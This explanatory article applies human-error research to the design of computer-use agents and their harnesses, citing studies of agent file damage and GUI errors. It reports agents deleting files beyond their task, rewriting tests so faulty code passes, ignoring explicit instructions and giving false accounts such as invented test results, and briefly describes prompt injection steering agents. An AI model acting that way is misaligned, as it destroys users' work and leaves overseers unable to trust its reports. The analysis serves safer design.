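# Error-tolerant interface design for safer computer-use agents

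## What error-tolerant design means, and how an agent uses a computer

Error-tolerant interface design means building software on the assumption that whoever operates it will sometimes make mistakes. Designers try to prevent errors where they can, make the rest visible, and make their effects easy to reverse. They developed this practice for human users, but it now also has to work for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software for a person through the screen, keyboard and mouse or through commands and tool calls.

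An accident in November 2026 illustrates the problem. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI system Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and Baude's entire current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (6 November 2026). Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives the fullest account. Claude reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it, and listed the lost files as the final syllabus for the fall 2026 term and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it.

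*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to 4 November and notes that neither the Claude model nor the interface it used is public. The cause isn't publicly known either. A misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools or overly broad permissions could each explain it.

Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, the file-synchronisation service that held the folder. Dropbox automatically keeps earlier versions of files, and copies of deleted ones, for a limited period, so neither Baude nor Claude had to foresee the accident. Without such a history the loss could well have been permanent, because a delete command normally bypasses the trash folder that catches what a person deletes with the mouse. A snapshot (a saved copy of the folder's state) taken before the task would also have helped, as would agent software that moved files to a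 holding folder instead of erasing them. Limiting the agent's write permission to the old notes would have protected the syllabus, though not the notes.

The reports disagree on what Claude's message said about recovering the files. In Sina's version, the files are not yet restored, and Claude asks whether Baude can recover them through Dropbox or whether it should try. In PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), a Polish report, the message states that recovery is impossible. Both are translations from English, and the question about Dropbox fits the first reading better. But a user who received the second message might have stopped looking for files that could be restored in a few clicks. An agent that reports an error also has to be right about whether the damage is reversible, which it often can't reliably determine unless the software provides that information.

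### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 the Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 spacecraft on the way to Mars after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The error triggered a test sequence meant only for use on the ground, and the craft began to tumble. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asked why the magazine *Science* had put the loss down to bad luck rather than bad design. Engineers expect electrical noise on a communication line and build in codes that detect and correct the resulting errors. If noise had corrupted the signal to Phobos, people would have blamed the system's designers. Norman argued that human error is at least as predictable as noise, and that designers should treat it the same way.

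The same essay describes a case closer to Baude's. Exxon fired a computer operator in Houston for erasing copies of thousands of documents that might have been relevant to the Alaskan oil spill. The operator argued that none of the tapes carried a "Do Not Destroy" label. Norman thought too few facts had been published to judge the case, but held that a well-designed system would not have let the documents' survival depend on a label. An instruction in an agent's prompt to leave certain files alone is the same kind of label. Cross similarly argues that withholding write access from an agent is a stronger guarantee than relying on its interpretation of a request.

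Norman had set out the underlying programme in 1983, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, which held that a design should minimise both the frequency of errors and their effects. The paper applied this to slips, where the intention is right but the execution goes wrong, rather than mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a summary in a later textbook, condenses one of its lessons to the advice that, because people will err, designers should make the system insensitive to their errors. The revised edition of Norman's best-known book added a list of remedies, introduced by the standard that "It should not be possible for one simple error to cause widespread damage," which a delete command without a backup plainly fails. Designers should find and reduce the causes of error, check whether an action makes sense before carrying it out,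 help people discover errors, let them undo actions, and make actions that cannot be undone harder to do.

To prevent an error, designers have to anticipate it. *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) gives the example of cash machines that withhold the money until the customer has taken back the card. This is a forcing function, a design feature that blocks an action until some condition is met. It works because the designers knew that people often forget the card but seldom forget the money they came for. Undo, which restores the state before an action, doesn't require such knowledge. It covers even errors that nobody anticipated, provided that someone notices them in time and their effects have not left the computer. Because researchers have studied people's errors for decades but agents' errors for only a few years, designers have good reason to rely more on reversal when the user is an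 agent.

Reversible actions also entered interface design through direct manipulation. Ben Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation* (1983) described systems whose users operate on visible objects instead of writing in a command language. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, by Edwin Hutchins and colleagues, reproduces his 1982 definition. Under this definition, the object of interest stays in view, and the user works with physical actions or labelled buttons instead of complex syntax. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect is visible at once. For example, a user who drags a file to a trash can sees it go and can drag it out again if that was a mistake.

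In 1990 Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich turned ideas of this kind into heuristics, rules of thumb for evaluating an interface. Nielsen's later list of ten includes preventing errors, giving users control and freedom through clear exits and undo, and helping users recognise, diagnose and recover from errors. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten with agents in mind and concluded that five, including user control and freedom, need adapting.

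### How an agent operates a computer

The model, the part of an agent that interprets and decides, cannot click or delete anything by itself. It produces text. A second program, the harness, carries out the model's tool calls, shows it the results and asks the person for approval where its rules require that. The two work in a loop:

1. The person states a goal, such as updating the page numbers in a set of notes. The harness passes it to the model together with a list of the tools available.
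2. The harness collects an observation. This may be a screenshot. It may instead be the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on the screen that software exposes for screen readers and similar aids. An agent that works through commands gets text, such as a list of the files in a folder.
3. The model reads the goal, the record of earlier steps and the new observation, and answers with a tool call: a structured request to click at a certain point, type some text or run a command.
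4. The harness checks the call against its rules, pauses for approval if necessary, and executes it.
5. The call takes effect. A menu opens, a file disappears, an email goes out.
6. The harness collects the next observation, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or the harness reaches a limit. Liu and colleagues, for example, allowed their agents 30 steps.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, gives applications a common way to offer tools to agents. An application's MCP server lists each tool with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, so an agent can call a function such as "delete file" directly instead of finding and clicking a button.

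Step 4 is where a harness can stop an action before it has any effect, but how much the harness can tell about the action varies widely. A click at given coordinates looks the same whether the button reads "Save" or "Delete". The accessibility tree usually supplies the button's name, if the application's developer gave it one. A command is readable text, but one line can start a script that removes thousands of files. An MCP call names the operation and its target, but the harness has to rely on that description being accurate. None of these routes shows by itself whether the application keeps a copy of what it deletes.

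### Where agents differ from human users

A screenshot-based agent sees separate still images, while a person watches the screen continuously, so the agent misses whatever appears and vanishes between two screenshots. Liu and colleagues describe an interface that signals its state through a brief or hover-only cue, which the agent misses and then misinterprets. Similarly, many mail programs show an "Undo" button for a few seconds after the user presses "Send", and the button may be gone by the agent's next screenshot. The immediately visible effect in Shneiderman's definition depends on someone looking at that moment. Liu and colleagues also describe agents that get stuck in an error state because the way back is behind a hidden shortcut. They present both cases as examples of how a heuristic can fail, not as evidence of how often agents fail in these ways.

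Speed is a less obvious difference, because agents that click through menus are often slow. Each step waits for the model, and Liu and colleagues note that current agents are less efficient than human experts. The danger is in commands that act on many things at once. Cross describes an unverified account from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify only a test copy of some files and leave the originals alone. The folders contained a Windows directory junction, an entry that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a different one. The agent mistook the originals for files it was allowed to change and deleted roughly 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds.

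That is about 470 files a second. A supervisor who took ten seconds to notice and press "stop" would have lost more than 4,600. The deletion also wiped the local Git history, the record of earlier versions that a programmer would normally use to recover files. If the account is accurate, the developer had given the right instruction and had a means of recovery, but the same error defeated both. Baude's files survived because Dropbox kept its history of them after they were deleted from the folder.

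An agent may also never notice the harm. Someone who deletes the wrong file by hand will probably want it next week and find it missing, but an agent's involvement generally ends with the task, and its next session may start with no memory of the last. Deleting the wrong file produces no error message because the command succeeded, so if the final observation looks right, nothing prompts a further check. Claude did catch the deletion of Baude's notes, but a designer can't count on that. The designer has to keep the evidence and a way to undo the action available until a person might plausibly come looking, which for lecture notes could be the following year.

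### Who could make the errors recoverable

Three parties can help: the platform, app developers and the agent builder. The platform is the maker of the operating system, browser or hosting service on which apps and agents run. It can keep snapshots and old versions below the level of any single program, and it can restrict what an agent reaches. But it can't tell what a change means, since a file system records that a document changed, not whether the change was an error. App developers know what changes mean in their own product. The developer of a calendar, for example, knows that deleting a meeting also sends cancellations to the guests, and can build an undo that accounts for both. The agent builder, which supplies the model, the harness or both, is the only one of the three that can compare the person's request with the agent's actions. It can therefore check whether deleting a syllabus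 has anything to do with a request to update page numbers.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), which distils 14 principles from research on how people use computers, instead recommends that designers share responsibility for recovery between the agent and the user. It also recommends prioritising serious errors, including errors of commission, in which the agent does something wrong rather than failing to act. This is sensible guidance for the conversation after an error, but the agent and the user can only use means of recovery that a platform, an app developer or an agent builder has already put in place. Claude could suggest Dropbox as a possibility, and Baude could act on the suggestion, because Dropbox had been keeping versions all along.

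## Sorting agent errors: slips, mistakes and mode errors

Dropbox could have restored Baude's notes whatever had caused the deletion, but a designer who wants to prevent an error has to know what kind of error it is. A clearer label helps an agent that clicks the wrong button, but not one that has misunderstood its task. Psychologists categorized human errors around 1980, and most of their categories have some counterpart in agents, though often with a different cause.

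The same action can be a slip or a mistake, and the clicks would look the same in a log either way. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the public a false warning of a missile attack. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the software used the same screens, wording and confirmation steps for drills and real alerts, so someone who meant to run a drill could easily have sent a real alert by a slip. This employee meant to send a real alert, so from his point of view the error was a mistake rather than a slip.

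### The human categories and their nearest agent cases

Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, classed an error in forming an intention as a mistake and any later error as a slip. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He explained them with a model in which an intention activates a set of stored routines, and each routine runs once the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. Because the match doesn't have to be exact, a driver can chat to a passenger on the way home, but the wrong routine can also run. For example, a driver who means to stop at the fish store, which is on almost the same route, can easily drive straight home instead.

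Norman's design rules followed in 1983 in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. The versions here come from *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*.

In a capture error, a familiar sequence takes over from a similar but rarer one. Someone who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King". Norman's rule is to avoid overlapping command sequences. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that came close to this error. Its task was to export a slide as an image named res.png. It opened the export dialog, chose the PNG format and then, as in many exports, went straight for "Save" without entering the name.

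A description error happens when the intention is right but too loosely specified, so the action is performed on a similar object instead. One person threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Another meant to pour rice into a measuring cup but poured cooking oil, because both were in glass containers on the counter. The design rule is to make things with different functions look different. For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed a user whose agent made this kind of error, repeatedly opening Feishu, a workplace app, instead of the similar-looking Edge browser.

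Something in the surroundings can also trigger an unintended action, which Norman called a data-driven error. A man standing in front of a room wanted to phone the department secretary to tell her its number, but dialled the room number instead of hers. Norman's 1983 inferences include no rule for this type. The nearest agent case is prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file steers the agent into doing something its user never asked for. The resemblance is only partial because an attacker plants the text deliberately, so restricting what the agent can access matters more than decluttering the screen.

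Loss-of-activation errors are failures of memory. One of Norman's informants walked to the bedroom, forgot why, went back to the dining room and only there noticed the dirty glasses that had prompted the trip. Norman recommended reminders for such errors, which the psychologist James Reason calls lapses. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason contrasts a nurse who delivers a dose of medication late, which is a lapse, with a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip. An agent can literally lose an instruction when a session grows too long for the model to take in at once and the harness compresses the record. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this in 28 of the 290 public reports they studied.

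The mode error got its name from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, trying to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then made the damage impossible to undo. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2007) give the simpler example of deleting a file while in the wrong directory. Bu and colleagues recorded a similar error by an agent that had to save processor statistics to a file on the Desktop. It gave only a file name, possibly because it assumed that the terminal was already working in the Desktop folder, and the file ended up in the user's home directory. Norman's rule is that a system should make its state clearly available, ideally in an unambiguous form.

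Mode errors are hard to classify as either slips or mistakes. Norman's 1980 report counted misjudging the situation as a source of mistakes, but the 1981 paper lists mode errors as slips because the person acts correctly for the situation they believe they are in. For a designer, the label matters less than the remedy, which is to give the agent the right information about the state, since with it the agent would probably have acted correctly.

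Reason also divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that the dose needs adjusting makes a knowledge-based one. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, one agent took "spreadsheet" to mean a survey and produced a questionnaire. Another couldn't interpret the symbol for a heated seat on a car's icon-only settings screen. The second agent fairly clearly lacked knowledge that a text label would have supplied.

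### What carries over and what doesn't

Norman and Reason explain slips largely by attention and habit. People do routine tasks while thinking about something else, and Norman suspected that they slip more as they become more skilled. This doesn't describe language models well, and there is no obvious reason for more capable models to slip more often.

The interface conditions that lead people into error apply to agents better than the psychological explanations do. Lookalike icons, hidden states and ambiguous names make it hard for any user to pick the right action. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that agents click small buttons less accurately, as people do with a mouse. Another interviewee laid a grid over the screen image to help, but the agent often got one coordinate right and the other wrong, which is not how a hand slips. The same remedy can work even where the causes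 differ, as a bigger button helps both agents and people.

Reason advises changing the conditions under which people work, since nobody can change the human condition. Agent builders can retrain their models, but the advice still applies to app developers, who can't and have to cope with agents built on many different models. Reason also describes recurrent error traps, which are situations that keep producing the same error in different people. Copies of one model are presumably more alike than any group of people, so a trap in a popular app could cause the same error in many users' agents.

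The analogy with human error is difficult to apply to intentions. People can usually say what they meant to do. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the text the model writes before acting, such as "click the Back button", next to the coordinates of the click. If the two don't match, the error looks like a slip, and a program can sometimes detect the mismatch before the click happens. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a second model to compare each proposed click with the screenshot and to keep a summary of progress. With its help, the average success rate of Google's Gemini-3-Flash across three sets of web, mobile and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. They also point out that checkers that rely on the stated intent can approve a misplaced click because the sentence describing it is sensible. Stated intent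 is also imperfect evidence because the text a model writes may not reflect what produced the action.

People's ability to catch their own slips doesn't carry over well to agents either. Norman reasoned that catching a slip requires a monitor that compares what was supposed to happen with what did. Many people in his collection caught their own slips, sometimes in the middle of the act, but the agents in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected usually didn't catch theirs.

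### What 290 reports of damaged files contain

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers host code and report bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61) and the code editor Cursor (37). The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

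In 130 reports, the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. These break down as follows, with some reports counted more than once:

- In 76, the agent pursued a wrong goal. Some agents deleted files when the user had asked them to archive or rename them, and others rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass it.
- In 50, it understood the task but went too far. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.
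- In 27, it used a tool incorrectly. A badly quoted command wiped an entire drive.

The model also failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports, more often because it ignored them (38) than because they were lost in compression. One agent explained that it gets focused on the problem and skips checking the rules. It generated this explanation after the fact, so the explanation doesn't show that anything like distraction took place.

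Zhong and colleagues assessed the consequences in the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and other writes made up 44%, deletions 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords, which undo cannot reverse, 17%. Where the report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave false accounts, for example by inventing test results. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to reverse and 31% were easy to reverse.

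These figures describe what people chose to report. Someone who loses a home directory is likely to post about it, while someone who restores a file in two clicks probably isn't, so 40% is likely too high as an estimate for agent errors in general. The 83% of users who noticed immediately is probably too high as well, because people can't report damage they haven't discovered. The study also has no count of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't give an error rate. The "wrong goal" label is a judgment based on a written account. An agent that deletes a file it was supposed to rename may have misunderstood the request or botched the renaming, and a short bug report often doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

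The harness, the software surrounding the model, contributed to the problem in 218 of the 290 reports, and the model contributed in 168. These counts probably overstate the harness's share of actual accidents, because 83 reports describe weaknesses without any demonstrated harm, and people who write such reports are often looking for holes in a product's safeguards.

### Errors on the screen

Most of Zhong and colleagues' cases involve coding agents working with files. For agents that work through a graphical interface, Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 tests of whether an agent can recover from an error. They started from 1,500 failed attempts by 12 agents at OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Human experts located the step that caused each failure and assigned it one or more of 11 error types. In each test, an agent takes over after the error and tries to finish the task.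 The last column of the table is this section's reading of Norman's and Reason's categories, not the researchers'.

| Error type in GUI-RobustEval | Count | Tasks finished after the error | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise click or drag | 105 | 35.2% | Slip |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% | Unclear |
| Missed a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% | Lapse or capture error |
| Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% | Description error |
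| Unsuitable shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% | Slip or mistake |
| Wrong file, cell range or slide | 40 | 12.7% | Description or mode error |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% | Any |
| Lack of knowledge | 31 | 22.9% | Knowledge-based mistake |
| Misunderstood the objective | 23 | 16.7% | Mistake |
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% | Slip |
| Failed to stop when finished or blocked | 13 | 11.1% | Failure to monitor progress |

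Reason predicted that omissions would be the most frequent human error, because people can miss a step while forming a plan, remembering it, carrying it out or checking it. In these agent counts, missed steps rank only third, behind imprecise clicks. The counts cover agents from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the proportions have probably changed.

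The recovery rates, averaged over five agents, are more useful for deciding what to fix. Agents finished the task fairly often after making a typing error or clicking the wrong button, but rarely after working on the wrong file or misunderstanding the objective. This is probably because clicking the wrong button tends to produce a visibly wrong screen, while an edit to the wrong file can look normal.

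Several of the labels describe what happened without explaining why. GUI-RobustEval classifies the statistics file that went to the wrong folder as a "wrong value", but a mode error explains it better and leads to a different fix. Lee and colleagues' 12 error types sometimes come closer to identifying causes. One is typing without first selecting the search field, which is effectively a mode error, although they don't call it one.

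To learn what failures users encounter, Zhang and colleagues screened 1,850 Reddit posts, kept 221 about graphical agents going wrong, and interviewed 14 users. They sort failures by stage: understanding the request, acting, producing output, and handling feedback. This order is convenient for tracing a failure, but it groups together errors with different causes. An agent that kept selecting spreadsheet columns "off by one" appears under poor error handling because it never noticed the mistake, although the original error was a slip. A small slip by another agent stopped a long screen recording and permanently lost all the footage.

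One of the posts describes an error that doesn't fit any category in the human taxonomy. The agent announced a click at (637, 20), but the click landed at (1274, 40). Both coordinates had exactly doubled, which suggests that the screenshot and the screen were using different scales. If so, the model chose correctly and the program between the model and the screen moved the click, so training or relabelling wouldn't fix the error.

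### Two deletions

Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead. A Unix-style shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces an unquoted tilde with the path of the home directory before the delete command runs, so the command never receives the file's name. This is a slip, because the agent planned the right action but wrote the wrong command. More precisely, it is a description error, since the tilde could refer to either the file or the home directory. It would be a knowledge-based mistake if the model didn't know about the substitution, but that is unlikely because the rule is elementary. Asking the same model what the command does would help check this. Either way, a delete function that takes file names literally, without passing them through a shell, would have removed only the file named "~".

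The unverified case of the 48,000 deleted project files is harder to classify. If the agent meant to work on the test copy and took the directory junction, which led elsewhere, for an ordinary folder, it made a description error. This also resembles a mode error, since deleting the contents of an ordinary folder would have been fine. If the agent recognised the link but wrongly concluded that it was allowed to change the files behind it, it made a mistake rather than a slip. Only a record of what the model saw and wrote before the command could show which error occurred.

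One remedy covers all these readings. A harness can work out where a path really leads and block the command if that location is outside the folders the agent is allowed to change. The error also destroyed the means of undoing it, as with Norman's text editor, so the backup has to be kept somewhere the agent can't write.

### When the goal itself is wrong

Much of this would not help when the agent has the wrong goal, which is the largest group in Zhong and colleagues' count. Of the 130 reports in which the model did something the user didn't want, 76 involved a wrong goal, so a developer who only makes controls slip-proof leaves more than half of these cases unaddressed. An agent that has decided to delete files instead of archiving them will easily find a well-labelled "Delete" button, and the clear label may even help it delete them faster.

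In GUI-RobustEval, by contrast, misunderstood objectives account for only 23 of 518 labels. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers found their cases. People rarely file bug reports about misplaced clicks that did no harm, and OSWorld's tasks have fairly definite instructions, which leave less to misunderstand than everyday requests. The share of misunderstood objectives in products will vary between these two results, depending on what people ask of the agent and how much damage a stray click can do.

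When an agent has the wrong goal, design effort shifts from labels and layout to measures that work whatever the cause of the error. The holding folder and the narrower write permission, which would have helped Baude, protect files equally from slips and misunderstandings. Undo helps less with the rewritten tests, because the result looks like success and nobody has a reason to reverse it. Catching them requires comparing the result with the original request, which is the agent builder's job.

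### Sorting a product's own error log

A team can sort its own errors by asking a few questions in this order. Norman found that most slips have several causes, so an error may need more than one label.

1. Is the record complete enough? It should contain the request, the instructions in force, the screenshot or text the model received, what the model wrote before acting, the exact action and the resulting change. "Model error" is not a sufficient cause. Norman's objection in the Phobos 1 case applies here too: blaming the operator leaves the error-prone situation in place.
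2. Did the action match the stated intent? If the click landed beside its target, check the harness for scaling errors, then enlarge the target or offer a direct tool call. If it landed on a lookalike, change the name or appearance of one of the two.
3. Would the action have been right in another folder, account, window or mode? Then include the current state in what the agent receives.
4. Was a step or an instruction missing? If the harness had dropped the instruction, it should put it back after each compression. If the model had the instruction and ignored it, another reminder is a weak remedy, and a permission that blocks the action is better.
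5. Did text from a file or web page prompt the action? Treat that as a security problem, and cut off the agent's access to whatever the task doesn't need.
6. If none of these fits, the error is probably a mistake. Missing knowledge calls for labels or documentation, an ambiguous request for a question to the user, and an overly broad plan for narrower permissions.
7. What did the error cost, and could anyone reverse it? Reason notes that the consequences of an error depend mostly on the circumstances: switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is harmless, while a wrongly operated control contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. A rare slip that destroys data for good should therefore come before a frequent one that the user can undo.

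## Designing screens and controls that make errors less likely

App developers control much of the information an agent needs to avoid mode errors, so modes are a good place to start when redesigning a screen.

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC who campaigned against modes, defined a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for some time, belongs to no particular object, and only affects how the system interprets input. Caps Lock fits this definition. Jef Raskin's definition, in *The Humane Interface* (2000), also takes the user into account. It says an interface is modal for a given gesture if its response depends on the current state and that state is not the user's locus of attention, or what the user is attending to at that moment. By this definition, Caps Lock is not a mode for a typist who has just switched it on and still has it in mind, but it becomes one when the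 typist forgets it.

Raskin's version is more useful for agents. An agent's closest equivalent to a locus of attention is the model's current input, so the same screen can be modal for an agent and modeless for the person watching it. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes an agent trying to change a departure airport on a web page. Its software passed on only some of the page's elements, leaving out an open dialog that a person would have seen immediately and that blocked everything behind it. The agent clicked the airport field, saw no change, switched to the keyboard and accidentally reloaded the page, which closed the dialog.

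Designers can rarely remove modes altogether. Even the Apple Macintosh, which had a reputation for being modeless, has them. Typing can rename a selected file but does little when nothing is selected.

### Sounds, pedals and a pink screen

In 1986 Andrew Monk tested a system that played a sound at each keystroke, with a pitch that depended on which of two modes the system was in. The sounds cut mode errors by a third, according to *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992). Because the sound came only after each key press, it couldn't prevent the first wrong keystroke, but it could warn the user before the second.

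Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton compared cues that are present before the user acts. They used a simplified version of vi, a text editor in which the same letter keys either insert text or move the cursor. Twelve expert and twelve novice users had to insert a string after each of 75 capitalised words, while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds with a number to click. In some conditions they switched modes with the "i" and Escape keys, and in others they held down a piano's sustain pedal to insert text and released it to move the cursor. The researchers tested both methods with and without a screen that turned dark pink during insertion.

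The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors significantly, but the pedal had the larger effect. The method of switching explained 11.0% to 15.6% of the variance in error counts, depending on whether redundant presses of Escape counted as errors, and the pink screen explained 4.1% to 4.8%. The pedal also helped people get back to work faster after an interruption, while the screen colour made no difference. Sellen and colleagues point out that these percentages depend partly on how noticeable each cue was, so a flashing screen might have done better.

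A second experiment, with fifteen experts, tested whether the benefit came from using a foot. It added a latching pedal, which users pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it. The held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than either the latching pedal or the keyboard. The latching pedal did no better than the keyboard unless redundant Escapes counted as errors. So the benefit came from having to hold the pedal down to stay in insert mode. A small drawback was that people sometimes typed a fraction of a second before moving the pedal, which happened 18 times with the held pedal and twice with the latching one.

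Raskin used the term "quasimode" for a state that lasts only while the user keeps doing something, such as holding down Shift. Caps Lock is a mode because it stays on after the user releases the key.

### Which cures reach an agent

An agent that receives only screenshots can't hear Monk's sounds or feel a pedal. It can see the pink screen but has to infer what pink means, so a permanent line of text such as "Inserting text" is safer.

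The idea behind the pedal can still apply if each action specifies the state it depends on. The agent saved the processor statistics in the wrong folder because it gave only a file name, and the terminal supplied the folder. A save function that accepts only full paths no longer depends on the terminal's folder. Harnesses can do the same for modifier keys by offering "Ctrl+click" as a single action that presses and releases the key.

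Agents often have to infer keyboard focus, which determines where typed text goes, from a thin cursor or a faint outline. In a case from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent typed a message while the text box lacked focus. The text went into Firefox's quick-find bar, and the agent then typed it again the same way. An action that names the field to type into would have avoided both errors.

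Even a good on-screen indicator can't help an agent if the harness doesn't pass it on. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to tools that gave agents evidence about the screen that was nonexistent, stale, or didn't belong to the live target. A tool in one desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, reports a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels whatever the actual size. In another agent, the screenshot shows the target but not which window will receive the click. Agent builders have to fix these problems because app developers can't.

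### The UI-Verse experiment

Liu and colleagues tested how much screen design alone could help. They built UI-Verse, a set of versions of a small word processor that all have the same 63 functions. The baseline versions follow Nielsen's ten heuristics, and the revised versions add one or all of four more:

- **Perceivable states:** large buttons with visible text labels replace small icons whose names appear only when the pointer hovers over them.
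- **Stable layout and consistent controls:** for example, buttons for rotating and moving an image replace dragging.
- **Step-by-step controls:** each stage offers an explicit way forward and back, so the agent doesn't need hidden shortcuts or gestures.
- **Documented skills:** the application provides recurring procedures as operations an agent can carry out, as well as help text.

They tested three agents. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model that accepts images, and OpenCUA-7B is trained specifically for computer use. Agent-S3 combines GPT-5.4-Mini, which plans, with UI-TARS-7B, which locates controls on the screen. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed on the baseline and revised screens.

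| Heuristics added | Qwen3-VL | OpenCUA | Agent-S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceivable states | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.12 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.49 |
| Stable layout and controls | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.45 |
| Step-by-step controls | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.40 |
| Documented skills | 0.03 → 0.38 | 0.08 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.41 |
| All four | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.12 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.61 |

With all four additions, Qwen3-VL and Agent-S3 also took about half as long. The table doesn't show which heuristic is best, because the researchers designed separate tasks for each comparison. Qwen3-VL's baseline score ranges from 0.03 to 0.26 across these comparisons.

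When states were easier to perceive, fewer of Agent-S3's runs failed through misplaced actions, but more failed through faulty reasoning. People who reviewed the failed runs judged that misplaced actions accounted for 0.11 of all runs, down from 0.33, and faulty reasoning for 0.33, up from 0.26. Agents that used to get stuck at a button probably now got far enough to fail at something harder.

The gains are large, but they probably overstate what a developer would see today. Two of the agents run on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the third plans with a "mini" model. Current leading models are far more capable and may need less help to identify an unlabelled icon. The researchers also chose tasks that depend on the parts of the screen they had changed, so the results don't show how much a whole day's work would improve.

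The more important limitation for safety is that the experiment measured success, not damage. An agent that gets lost in a menu and one that overwrites the document both count as failures, so a redesign could double the success rate without preventing any destructive errors.

### Where people and agents need different things

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the revised screens were worse for people. Four volunteer researchers with backgrounds in computer science and AI compared six screenshots of each version for appearance, fluency, layout and usability, and mostly judged them equal. This is fairly weak evidence, because the volunteers didn't do any work in either version, so their ratings don't show whether larger buttons slow down someone who edits documents all day.

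Some conflicts between what suits people and what suits agents are easy to foresee. A person can drag an image into place and judge its position by eye, which is the kind of direct manipulation Shneiderman recommended, but an agent does better with a button. People also benefit from several routes to the same function, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend a single explicit path for agents. In both cases, a developer can often add the agent's control and keep the person's, although text labels for 63 functions would take up a lot of the screen.

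Designers can move labels off the screen for some agents. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) presents a design system, based on three controlled studies, for interfaces that people and agents share. Agents' performance depended on how much of the controls' meaning they could get from the interface's representation, and the visual design could vary substantially as long as that meaning was preserved. An accessibility tree can hold a full description of a button that looks like a bare icon. This also helps blind people who use screen readers, but it doesn't help agents that work only from screenshots.

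Familiar layouts can mislead agents too. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), an assessment of agents as aids for blind users, describes an agent that looked for the comment button under the "Review" tab, where Microsoft's documentation places it, although the screen showed it under "Home". Moving a control to suit people better may therefore confuse agents that learned the old location. Another agent, asked to make a 3D pie chart, chose the first, default pie chart instead. Defaults should therefore be harmless, especially in dialogs that can delete something.

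### Blocking the wrong action

Better labels make the right action easier to choose, but designers can also block the wrong action with a forcing function. An interlock, for example, stops a driver from shifting into reverse while the car is moving forward at speed. In the test set by Bu and colleagues, an agent pressed "Save" before naming its exported image. The interface could have kept "Save" inactive until the agent edited the name. But many people are happy with the suggested name, and this would force them to change it every time. Forcing functions are worth using mainly where an error is serious and the condition seldom interferes with legitimate work.

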